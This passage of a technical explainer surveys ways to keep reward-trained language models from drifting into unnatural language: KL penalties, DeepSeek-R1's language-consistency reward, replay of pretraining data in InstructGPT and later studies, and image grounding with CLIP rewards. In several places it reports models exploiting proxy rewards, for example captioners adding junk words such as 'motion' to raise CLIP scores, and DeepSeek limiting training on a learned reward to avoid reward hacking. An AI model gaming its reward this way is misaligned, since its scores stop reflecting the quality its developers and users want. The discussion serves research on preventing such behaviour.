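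Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with penalties of different strengths. At any given KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no measurably better gold scores. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have, so they set it to zero in the rest of their experiments.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its result on explicit KL penalties could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slowed the growth of KL, even without an explicit penalty. The researchers don't know why this indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

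The result is only indirect evidence about language drift, because Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at equal KL and didn't check whether the English was equally natural. It does count against the idea that a penalty gives more real quality per nat of KL. A penalty still has a practical advantage over early stopping, since it can hold the policy at some distance from the starting model. Without one, the KL keeps growing and someone has to choose when to stop. The result may also not carry over to rewards from a program that checks answers, which are much closer to the real goal, so a higher score at the same KL could be a real gain.

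Two later scaling studies support the curve but leave the question about the penalty open, because neither repeats the comparison between a penalised run and one that stops early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. The formula predicted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's texts, with half the error of a quadratic curve. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They again describe performance that can level off or decline past some KL budget, and their law also accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from.

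### The DeepSeek-R1 case

The best-documented case of drift in a large reasoning model occurred with a KL penalty in place. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models trained from the same 671-billion-parameter pretrained base. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reward training. Its reward depended only on whether its final answer was right and whether its reasoning was between the required tags, both of which simple programs checked. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing came from the pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages.

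For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company dealt with readability in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more of it following their examples. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, translated mixed reasoning into the language of the question. After people had checked the results, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on them.
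2. **Reward training with a language-consistency reward.** DeepSeek added to the reward the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.
3. **Retraining on filtered output.** The model from stage 2 wrote new solutions. DeepSeek discarded wrong answers, along with reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 examples, to which it added some 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned the base model again, starting from the pretrained weights.
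4. **A second round of reward training.** DeepSeek kept the language-consistency reward and, for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. It kept this last part short because longer training on a learned reward could lead to reward hacking.

Like the KL penalty, the language-consistency reward discourages drift without ruling it out. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 point, and a chain of thought with a tenth of its words in the wrong language loses 0.1. Mixing languages at that level still increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The language-consistency reward also covers only one kind of drift, the use of words from the wrong language. Clipped notes such as "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely?" would receive the full language-consistency reward, since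 every word is English.

To measure the effect on accuracy, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward but gradually got worse without it. The reward made little difference to scores on a mathematics benchmark and slightly lowered scores on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people preferred the more readable text. This is the paper's only controlled test of the language reward, and it used a model about a hundredth the size of R1.

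The scores of the full-size model after each stage give a broader picture, though each stage changed several things at once:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| After the first reward training | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
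| After retraining on filtered output | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

The largest losses came with the cold start, and DeepSeek attributes them to the small size of that dataset. The model regained most of its loss on AIME in the next stage, even though the language reward was now active. But the final model still scored below R1-Zero on the olympiad and the science questions. Making the reasoning readable may have reduced ability somewhat there, but the new training data could equally be responsible.

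DeepSeek said it added the cold start mainly to make a better product. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns when it reasoned. R1 wrote "I" more often, because the company had found that users liked first-person reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that this vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices and could lead users to trust the model more than they should. The fix was also incomplete, since R1 might still reason and answer in English when given a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

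### Weakening, refreshing or dropping the penalty

R1-Zero's penalty was weak in two respects. Its coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model, from which it measured KL, with the latest policy. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured distance from the initial model.

The formula for the best policy implies that every period multiplies the odds of jargon by another e^(1/β) if training reaches the optimum before each replacement of the reference. After *n* periods, the policy is the one that a fixed reference would have given with a coefficient of β/*n*. In the earlier example, β = 1 allowed 2.7% jargon. With a refreshed reference, the share reaches 6.9% after two periods and 99.6% after ten. R1-Zero trained for 26 periods of 400 steps. Its periods probably stopped short of the optimum, but a refreshed penalty still only slows the policy's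 drift without limiting the total.

Training a model to reason at length can take thousands of steps, over which the policy may need to move far from where it began. DeepSeek deliberately refreshed the reference model to allow this while keeping training stable. It also moved the KL penalty out of the reward. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so the total can grow large over a long answer, which may discourage long reasoning. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each answer against others to the same question and adds an estimate of the KL directly to the training loss.

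*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that this estimate can produce very large updates when a token has become much rarer under the policy than under the reference model. For each sampled token, the estimate is *u* − log *u* − 1, where *u* is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.01%, *u* is 1,000, and the update pushes the token's probability up with a weight of 999. Such updates add noise, and over many steps they can make the model's text worse. DeepSeek corrected the estimate by weighting it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that wrote the sample.

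DeepSeek also stopped using the same penalty strength for every task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that in some subjects, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results. The company kept the language-consistency reward for reasoning and for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools.

This division of labour makes sense given the penalty's original purposes. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it both to keep the text coherent and to keep the policy within the range where their learned reward model could be trusted. The second purpose largely disappears when a program checks mathematical answers, because the program works equally well on unfamiliar text. Coherence still matters, and DeepSeek handles part of it with a reward aimed at one visible symptom. Such a reward leaves the policy free to change in other ways, but it protects only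 against the kind of drift its designers thought to measure.

In 2025 alone, one leading developer refreshed the reference model, varied the penalty by subject and found reasons to omit it. Because these recipes all come from that company, they can't establish how common each choice is across the industry.

### What the penalty costs

The most direct drawback of the penalty is that the policy earns less reward. In the jargon example, with β = 0.5, the policy earns an average of 0.07 of the 1 point available. This is the intended effect if the point comes from jargon, but it is undesirable if the point comes from better reasoning. Finding a suitable β also takes several training runs, and the right value can change with the reward's scale or the random seed.

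The reference model has to process every text that the policy writes. Scoring a text takes less time than writing it, because a model can score all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write them one at a time. There can still be many tokens to score. Late in R1-Zero's training, each step used 512 answers of up to 65,536 tokens, or at most about 34 million tokens in total.

Developers also have to store the reference model. For a model of R1's size, a second copy takes about 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. DeepSeek's system loads the reference model to score a batch, then moves it out of GPU memory to make room for the next phase. Smaller projects can often avoid the second copy by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* used to save computation. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains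 a small set of additional ones, so switching those off restores the initial model.

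## Re-running pretraining during fine-tuning

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the initial model but gives it no more human writing to learn from. With replay, developers keep training the policy on its pretraining data while they train it for reward, so it continues learning to predict human text. Replay is also called supervised self-play (S2P) or multitask training, and Facebook used an early form of it to train its negotiation agents.

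### How replay works

In the simplest version, each training step has three parts:

1. The policy writes texts for a batch of task prompts. The task loss is low when these texts earn a high reward.
2. The policy reads a batch of pretraining text. The pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability it gives to each actual next token, just as in the original pretraining.
3. The optimiser adjusts the weights to lower a weighted sum of the two:

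$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{pretraining}}$$

The method is plain reward training when α is zero and little more than continued pretraining when α is very large. In the translation game, the first model trains again on human French-to-English translations, and the second on human English-to-German translations.

Replay and the KL penalty respond to different changes. The penalty rises when the policy writes something the initial model would not have, and the replay loss rises when the policy makes human text less probable. The jargon example shows how much this matters. Suppose the replayed texts answer the same prompts and, like the initial model's, contain 1% jargon, which again earns 1 extra point. A policy that uses jargon with probability *q* then maximises

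$$q + \alpha\,\big[0.99\log(1-q) + 0.01\log q\big]$$

| Weight (β or α) | Jargon under the best policy with a KL penalty | Jargon under the best policy with replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 10.0% |

Replay prevents the policy from abandoning English completely, because the replay loss grows without limit as the probability of English approaches zero. But it is worse at keeping jargon rare, because the replay loss, like perplexity on human text, hardly changes when jargon appears in a tenth of the policy's texts.

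In practice, replay may protect less than this, because the replayed text usually doesn't come from the task. A model with enough capacity could write natural English when it continues a web page and jargon when it sees a task prompt, with little increase in either loss.

### Mixing, alternating or training in sequence

Developers can also alternate between the two losses, making *l* reward updates and then *m* supervised ones, instead of adding the losses at every step. If the updates are small and of similar size, this is roughly the same as mixing with α = *m*/*l*, so the negotiators' four reward updates to one supervised update would correspond to an α of about 0.25. A third option is to finish all the supervised training first and then train only for reward, with no replay.

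Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, introduced the name S2P and compared six schedules:

- reward training first, then supervised training
- supervised training first, then reward training
- a random choice between the two at every step
- supervised training first, then alternating blocks
- the same alternation, with the speaker frozen after its first supervised training
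- the same alternation, with the speaker frozen only some of the time, at random

The researchers used two games. In one, a speaker uses an artificial language of 60 words to describe an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and a listener reconstructs the object. In the other, the speaker describes a photograph using a vocabulary of 100 English words, and the listener picks it out of ten. They scored the listener on messages in the target language, which in the picture game meant human captions. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a model still understands English than of how well it writes.

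In both games, models did better when supervised training came before reward training than when it came after. A smaller version of the object game, with one property and ten values, suggests why. Models that started with reward training invented their own words for the ten values and solved the game. When supervised training then taught them the correct meanings of a few words, the other invented meanings didn't change, so two words could end up with the same meaning. Models that learned the correct words first kept them and assigned the remaining words to the remaining values.

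In the picture game, supervised training followed only by reward training did much worse than the schedules that kept returning to human data. The differences among those schedules were small. Freezing the speaker helped slightly, but Lowe and colleagues doubt that the ranking would hold in another domain.

When training alternated between reward blocks and supervised blocks, the listener's score on human captions usually fell after each reward block, recovered in the next supervised block, and rose over the whole run. Developers using this schedule should compare checkpoints saved at the same point in the cycle, because a model saved just after a reward block will look more drifted than one saved a few updates later.

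Neither game used a model pretrained on a large general body of text. Today's language models are pretrained first, so the order is already settled for them. The more useful finding for these models is that starting with good English was not enough for the picture game's listener to keep it through reward training.

### Choosing the weight

Lu and colleagues tried three values of α in the translation game, adding the two losses at every step. Before the two models trained together, their German scored 15.7 BLEU. The table shows how much each method added to that score and how the English changed. The gains for α = 1 and α = 5 are calculated from the paper's comparison with seeded iterated learning, which beat them by 0.9 and 3.6 BLEU.

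| Method | Gain in German BLEU | English |
|---|---|---|
| First model frozen | 5.3 | unchanged |
| No replay | 11.3 | drifted badly |
| Replay, α = 0.1 | 11.8 | drifted |
| Replay, α = 1 | about 11.7 | stable |
| Replay, α = 5 | about 9.0 | stable |
| Seeded iterated learning | 12.6 | stable |

Lu and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off, in which a low α favours the task and a high α favours the language. The results support this for the step from 1 to 5, which lowered BLEU by 2.7, but not for the step from 0.1 to 1, which stopped the drift and lowered BLEU by only about 0.1, too little to mean much. At α = 1 the German was no worse than without any replay. Even at α = 5, replay improved BLEU more than freezing the first model did, so some change in the English was useful as long as human translations limited it.

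At the higher weights, the English scored up to 1.2 BLEU above that of iterated learning. It was also slightly better at identifying the right image, but a separate language model assigned it no higher probability than before. One would expect this from a method that keeps returning to a fixed set of human examples, because it can preserve the old language but does little to improve it.

A fixed pretraining set can also be too small. In a toy game with 3,125 possible objects, the language score under replay became unstable towards the end of training. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted its small pretraining set.

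### The late collapse

Replay failed more seriously in the follow-up by Lu and colleagues, where the English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. The collapse was reproducible in the averages over five random seeds. Raising α delayed it but lowered the German score. Lu and colleagues conclude in the main text that a larger α can't fix the problem, though they write in one figure caption that it might "delay or remove" the collapse.

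The researchers looked for a cause in the gradients, which give the direction in which each loss would change the weights. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. For the French-to-English model, the cosine between the task gradient and the pretraining gradient stayed around zero early in training, then began to turn negative when the English collapsed.

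A negative cosine means that learning the task makes the model worse at predicting the replayed text. Whether replay can still make up for this depends on more than the angle. If *g*ₜ and *g*ₚ are the task and pretraining gradients, φ is the angle between them and η is the step size, one small update changes the pretraining loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{pretraining}} \approx -\eta\,\|g_p\|\,\big(\|g_t\|\cos\varphi + \alpha\,\|g_p\|\big)$$

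The loss rises only if cos φ is below −α‖*g*ₚ‖/‖*g*ₜ‖. A mild conflict therefore doesn't raise the loss by itself, and a larger α means that only a stronger conflict will. This fits the finding that raising α delayed the drift.

The timing makes gradient conflict a plausible cause of the drift, but the drift may have come first and taken the model to a point where the task and human English required different weights. Lu and colleagues call the exact mechanism unclear. When they combined replay with iterated learning, the cosine didn't turn negative and the model's English didn't collapse, but that method changes the whole training cycle as well as the gradients. A more direct test would be to remove only the part of the task gradient that opposes the pretraining gradient and check whether the English still collapses.

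The researchers suspect the cause is a mismatch in the data. The models replayed translated talks while training on image captions, and word frequencies differ between the two. Replaying captions would test this, but it would require human-written English captions, which the game is meant to make unnecessary.

In the same comparison, the replay-trained model was still the best at predicting human translations even though its own English had collapsed, which suggests that replay may have been protecting the wrong ability. The jargon example has the same weakness.

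### Replay in InstructGPT

The best-known large-scale use of replay dates from 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that learned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human rankings and then used PPO with a KL penalty. The resulting models pleased their raters but did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks. To fix this, the researchers added replay, and called the combination PPO-ptx. It maximises

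$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here π_SFT is the model after training on the demonstrations, *z* is a piece of pretraining text and γ has the same role as α. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. This γ isn't comparable to the α of 1 in the translation game, because the task losses have different scales. For each text the policy wrote, it also trained on eight pretraining examples, or about 2 million over the run.

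These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when its prompt included a few worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO with a KL penalty and replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a paragraph (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
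| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Replay recovered all of the lost performance on two benchmarks and about three-quarters of it on the other two. Raters liked the models about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, by raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and measuring the penalty relative to the original GPT-3. The reward also fell sharply, whereas a γ of 20 or more did restore the scores. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to replies to customers' prompts. It doesn't stop the policy from changing its behaviour on other kinds of text, of which the replayed web pages cover a very wide range.

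The penalty was still needed with replay. Raters gave poor scores to models trained with replay and β at 0 or 2, and the best value was between 0.01 and 0.02. Longer training also brought some of the losses back. In a run twice as long, the smallest model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The decline was gradual, unlike the collapse in the translation game.

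Replay can also preserve habits that developers want to remove. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 model answered 31% of questions truthfully. PPO raised this to 55%, but adding replay brought it back down to 30%. At 175 billion parameters, replay caused a much smaller drop, from 76% to 71%.

These results measure the model's abilities and are weak evidence about language drift, because a model can fail a reading test while writing perfect English. The translation score is the most relevant, since it compares the model's English with human English. But the table doesn't show how much of the 13 BLEU drop came from drift, from poorer understanding of French, or from straying from the expected format.

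### How little replay is enough

Recent studies have measured replay much more systematically, mostly in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples and earns no reward. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, from emails to mathematics. Across 1,500 runs they varied the size of the model, the amount of new text and the share *p* of pretraining data in the mixture. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and found that it follows

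$$\Delta L_{\text{pretraining}} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{a}} + E$$

*D* is the number of different fine-tuning tokens and *N* is the number of parameters. *A*, *B*, *E*, *a* and β are constants fitted for each kind of text (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with the size of the model. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger by a factor of 1 + *Bp*.

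Because *B* ranges from a few hundred to about 9,000, even a tiny *p* can shrink the first term substantially. With the published constants, 1% replay divides that term by about 2 for Wikipedia articles, by 5 for computer code and by 28 for mathematics problems. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining data and caused little forgetting even without replay. The remaining term, *E*, is about 0.05 nats per token, and replay doesn't remove it. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate (the size of each update), which was higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining.

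In one of their runs, 1% replay amounted to only about 600,000 tokens. But the replayed text has to be varied. When the researchers used too few replay tokens in a long run, the model trained on the same ones repeatedly and overfitted to them, so it forgot more.

The 1% rule is a poor guide for reward training. InstructGPT used eight pretraining examples for each text the policy wrote, so nearly 90% of the examples were replay. With a ratio of four to one, its loss on pretraining text often rose during training. PPO updates are noisy and push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so PPO may need much more replay than imitation does.

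Replay can even help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million concerned the target subject. Adding general web text to the final stage of training lowered the loss on that subject. Without replay, the same improvement would have taken up to 1.87 times as much target data. They then fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Replay raised its accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by up to 2%.

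This seems to contradict the translation game, where a large α lowered the task score. The results probably differ because of how scarce the task data was. Kotha and Liang suggest that models overfit a small target set and that training is unstable just after the switch to new data, and replay eases both problems. Too much replay still hurt performance, and the limit was lower for code, which the web text largely excluded, than for mathematics or instructions.

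*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting when developers adapt a model to a new field. It also finds that including the field's text in pretraining kept its advantage at every level of replay tested, so replay is not a substitute for it.

Reward training might need less replay if it causes less forgetting. In on-policy training, such as PPO, the policy learns from texts it has just written. Each update favours something the policy already does some of the time, while supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards text it would never have written. This is a reason to expect smaller changes, but InstructGPT's PPO model still lost a great deal, even with a KL penalty, and scored below the purely supervised model on three of the four benchmarks in the table. The PPO model had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't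 isolate the effect of PPO. A fair test would train the same starting model each way to the same task score, then measure how natural the output is and which abilities remain.

### What replay costs

Replay requires pretraining data, which companies often don't publish even when they release a model's weights. Kotha and Liang had no access to Llama's pretraining data, so for the Basque experiment they used SlimPajama, a public collection of similar web text. For web navigation, they started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and replayed public instruction data. Both substitutes helped, so the replayed data doesn't have to match the original exactly.

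The initial model can also write the text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) calls this "self-generated replay". Training on these samples minimises the KL divergence from the initial model to the policy, which is the usual penalty with the two models swapped. This method needs no outside data, but the policy will also relearn the initial model's mistakes.

The extra computation depends on how much text developers replay. If a fraction ρ of training steps goes to replay, the run needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps to cover the same task data. That is about 1% more at ρ = 0.01 and twice as many at ρ = 0.5. In the translation game, Lu and colleagues needed 24 hours for 200,000 steps with replay and 17 without. For InstructGPT, using eight pretraining examples for each text the model wrote doubled the training time. A ratio of 32 gave better ratings in preliminary tests but took several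 times as long. The whole PPO-ptx run for the largest model still used less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

Replay may make up for some of this by allowing larger updates. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes models with 6 million parameters that learned English and then Spanish. With a high learning rate, they learned Spanish quickly but normally forgot more English, and replay largely prevented that. Ouyang and colleagues noticed something similar with PPO. Without replay, all their runs above a certain learning rate failed, while runs with replay were less sensitive to the learning rate.

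The effect of a mismatch between the old data and the new task is harder to quantify. Such a mismatch may have caused the late collapse in the translation game, and it could be a particular problem for reasoning models. Ordinary web pages contain few long chains of thought, so replaying those pages might keep a model's web prose natural while its reasoning turns into clipped notes. Readable reasoning would be a closer match, and developers with a collection like the one from DeepSeek-R1's cold start could keep replaying it throughout the reward training.

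## Grounding the language in images

Replay and the KL penalty use human text or an earlier model to keep a policy's language natural. Grounding instead uses something outside language, usually an image. The policy gets extra reward when its text matches the image, so a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning should receive less reward than an accurate one.

### Why fluency is not enough

Lee and colleagues explain the idea with an invented example in which one model has to tell another about two elephants and a lion. With no constraint on its language, the first model might write "floopy globber", which works once the second has learned the code. A reward for probable English rules out this gibberish, but the models could still use "democracy is a political system" to mean the animals. If the message also has to match a picture of them, the model has to write something like "a pair of elephants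 and a large feline".

Grounding in images prevents drift only if the model that judges the match between text and image learned English from people and doesn't adapt to the policy. A task about pictures isn't enough by itself. In GuessWhat?!, the language drifted when Zhu and colleagues trained all three models together.

### The reward and one training step

Lee and colleagues tested grounding in the translation game, in which one model turns French captions into English and a second turns that English into German. With both constraints in place, the first model's reward is

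$$R = \log p_B(\text{German}\mid\text{English}) + \beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(\text{English}) + \beta_G\log p_G(\text{image}\mid\text{English})$$

The first term measures task success, the second how probable the English is, and the third how well it matches the image. The two coefficients β set the weight of each constraint. One training step works as follows:

1. The first model writes an English message for a French caption, and the second model's log-probability for the correct German gives the task term, as in the ordinary game.
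2. A separate language model, trained on human English, computes the log-probability of the message.
3. An image-matching model, trained on photographs with English captions, scores how well the message identifies the photograph that the caption describes.
4. The optimiser adds up the three terms, subtracts a prediction of the reward as a baseline, and updates the first model with REINFORCE.

Suppose the message is "a punk sitting on a rock" and the photograph shows a child. If the second model has learned to translate "punk" as "child", the first term stays high. The second term also stays high because the sentence is good English. Only the image term is likely to fall. Neither translation model takes the photograph as input, so the image can influence the English only through this term.

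The three terms give one number for the whole message. Lee and colleagues also tried a language-model reward for each word, which gave worse results. They suspect that the first model learned mostly from this frequent feedback and too little from the task reward, which came only at the end of the message. The training loss also included a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens, but this didn't prevent the overuse of common words.

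### What the images added

These are the average BLEU scores over three runs with different random seeds:

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First model frozen, second model trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and a language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
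| Task reward, language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The language model in this table was trained on WikiText103, a standard collection of English text. Reward training without constraints lowered the first model's English BLEU by 14.8 points. Adding images alone recovered 1.8 of these points, adding the language model alone recovered 9.3, and adding both recovered 11.3, so most of the protection came from the language model's fluency constraint.

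Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models trained on captions from MS COCO, on captions from Flickr30k, and on all three collections together. Without images, English scores ranged from 23.60 to 25.05 and German scores from 27.60 to 27.67. With images, English scores ranged from 24.75 to 26.24 and German scores from 27.82 to 28.08. Across all four language models, images added 1.1 to 2.0 points to the English score and 0.2 to 1.0 to the German. No version regained the pretrained English score of 27.18, though the best came within a point of it.

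The choice of text for training the language model mattered about as much as the images. A language model trained on MS COCO captions reached 25.05 without images, compared with 23.65 for the WikiText model with images. A developer who has human writing in the right style might therefore gain more from training the language model on it than from adding images, though the best results used both.

The gain from images is small compared with the variation between runs. With the WikiText model, the standard deviation of the English score was 1.25 without images and 1.91 with them, so the difference of 2.02 is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Lee and colleagues report a significant difference (p < 0.02) for every language model, but their test compared individual English sentences from one run of each version. It shows that those two trained models differed, but another pair of runs could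 have come out differently. More convincingly, images improved the average English score in all five comparisons, four with a language model and one without.

A count of individual words gives a clearer picture of what each constraint does. The researchers took human translations of talks and checked how often a model used the same word as the human:

| Type of word | Task reward only | With a language model | With a language model and images |
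|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The language model restored many of the small grammatical words but hardly affected nouns and verbs, and it made adjectives worse. Adding images improved nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, the policy with only a language model produced "a player of white and red talking to a coach", which leaves out the football. With images as well, it produced "a football player in white and red talking to a coach". Lee and colleagues also found words that had swapped meanings, such as "punk" for "child", in the policy without constraints and, to a lesser extent, in the one with only a language model. They found none in the policy with both constraints.

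### When the image reward distorts language

Research on captioning shows that an image reward can itself cause drift. Many of these studies use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. CLIP converts an image and a sentence into two vectors, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well the image and sentence match.

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a captioning model on human captions, then used the similarity CLIP computes between an image and its caption as the reward. They wanted more detail than human captions give, since those often mention only the most obvious objects. They scored the results with CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with human ones and gives more weight to unusual phrases. They also used CLIP to search the test images for the one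 each caption described.

| Training | CIDEr | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human captions | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| Reward for CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| Reward for CLIP similarity | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| Reward for CIDEr and CLIP similarity | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| Reward for CLIP similarity and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% |

With the CLIP reward alone, the model's captions led to the right image more often than captions written by people, which did so 29.5% of the time, but the model's English became ungrammatical. A caption of an airport ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn", and a caption of cyclists ended "motion stance p". Since "motion" appeared near the end of both, the policy had probably learned to add a word that raised the score for many different images. CLIP was trained to match sentences with pictures, and nothing in that training required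 it to give ungrammatical sentences low scores.

Cho and colleagues fixed much of this by adding a second reward. They damaged human-written captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping and shuffling words, and trained CLIP's text component, with a small added network, to recognise the damage. The captioner's new reward was twice the CLIP similarity plus the estimated probability that the caption was grammatical. Like Lee and colleagues' combined reward, it has one term for meaning and another for form.

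CIDEr exaggerates the damage somewhat, because it also penalises correct details that the human captions leave out, such as a blue sign on a restaurant. People slightly preferred captions from the model trained with the combined reward to those from plain imitation (49% to 42%), even though the combined-reward model's CIDEr was almost 40 points lower.

Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*. Under a CLIP reward, CIDEr fell as low as 1.1, while the right image still ranked first for 43% of the captions. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) also links standard CLIP rewards to bad grammar, and uses a self-trained reward to reduce it.

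Moratelli and colleagues limited the damage by keeping the policy close to the initial model. Their method starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The captioner writes five captions for an image, and a CLIP-based scorer picks the best one, *y*_w. Training then minimises

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\sum_{i=1}^{4}\gamma_i\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x)}\Big)$$

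Here *x* is the image, the *y*ᵢ are the other four captions, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The weights γᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for captions that scored further below the best. The loss falls when the policy makes the best caption more probable than it was under the initial model and the others less probable. With the same scorer and image features, CIDEr was 81.7 instead of 1.1, and the right image ranked first 46.3% of the time instead of 43.4%, so the language improved greatly without reducing accuracy in finding the image. The method both replaced reinforcement learning and added the link to the initial model, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the link.

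### An image reward that kept the language natural

Image rewards don't always damage the language. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, trained captioners with REINFORCE and a frozen copy of CLIP, without a KL penalty or a grammar reward. For each caption *c*, CLIP had to pick out the right image *i* from a set of 100, and the reward was the log-probability it gave to that image:

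$$R = \log\frac{e^{m(c,i)}}{\sum_{i'} e^{m(c,i')}}$$

The score *m* measures how well a caption matches an image, and the sum covers all 100 images. The researchers noticed no repetition or ungrammatical text.

The new captions also helped people pick the right image from sets of ten similar ones. People chose correctly 47.6% of the time with the trained model's captions, compared with 36.2% with the same model's captions before reward training and 42.8% with the human captions. The human captions were a weak standard because they came from web pages and often made little sense outside them. One read "digital art selected for the #". For the same image, the trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

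On this dataset, CIDEr fell from 87.2 to 55.3 during reward training. The model had drifted far from the human captions by this measure, but its captions had become more useful to people. A drift score based on human text is limited by the quality of that text, and moving away from vague web captions can be an improvement.

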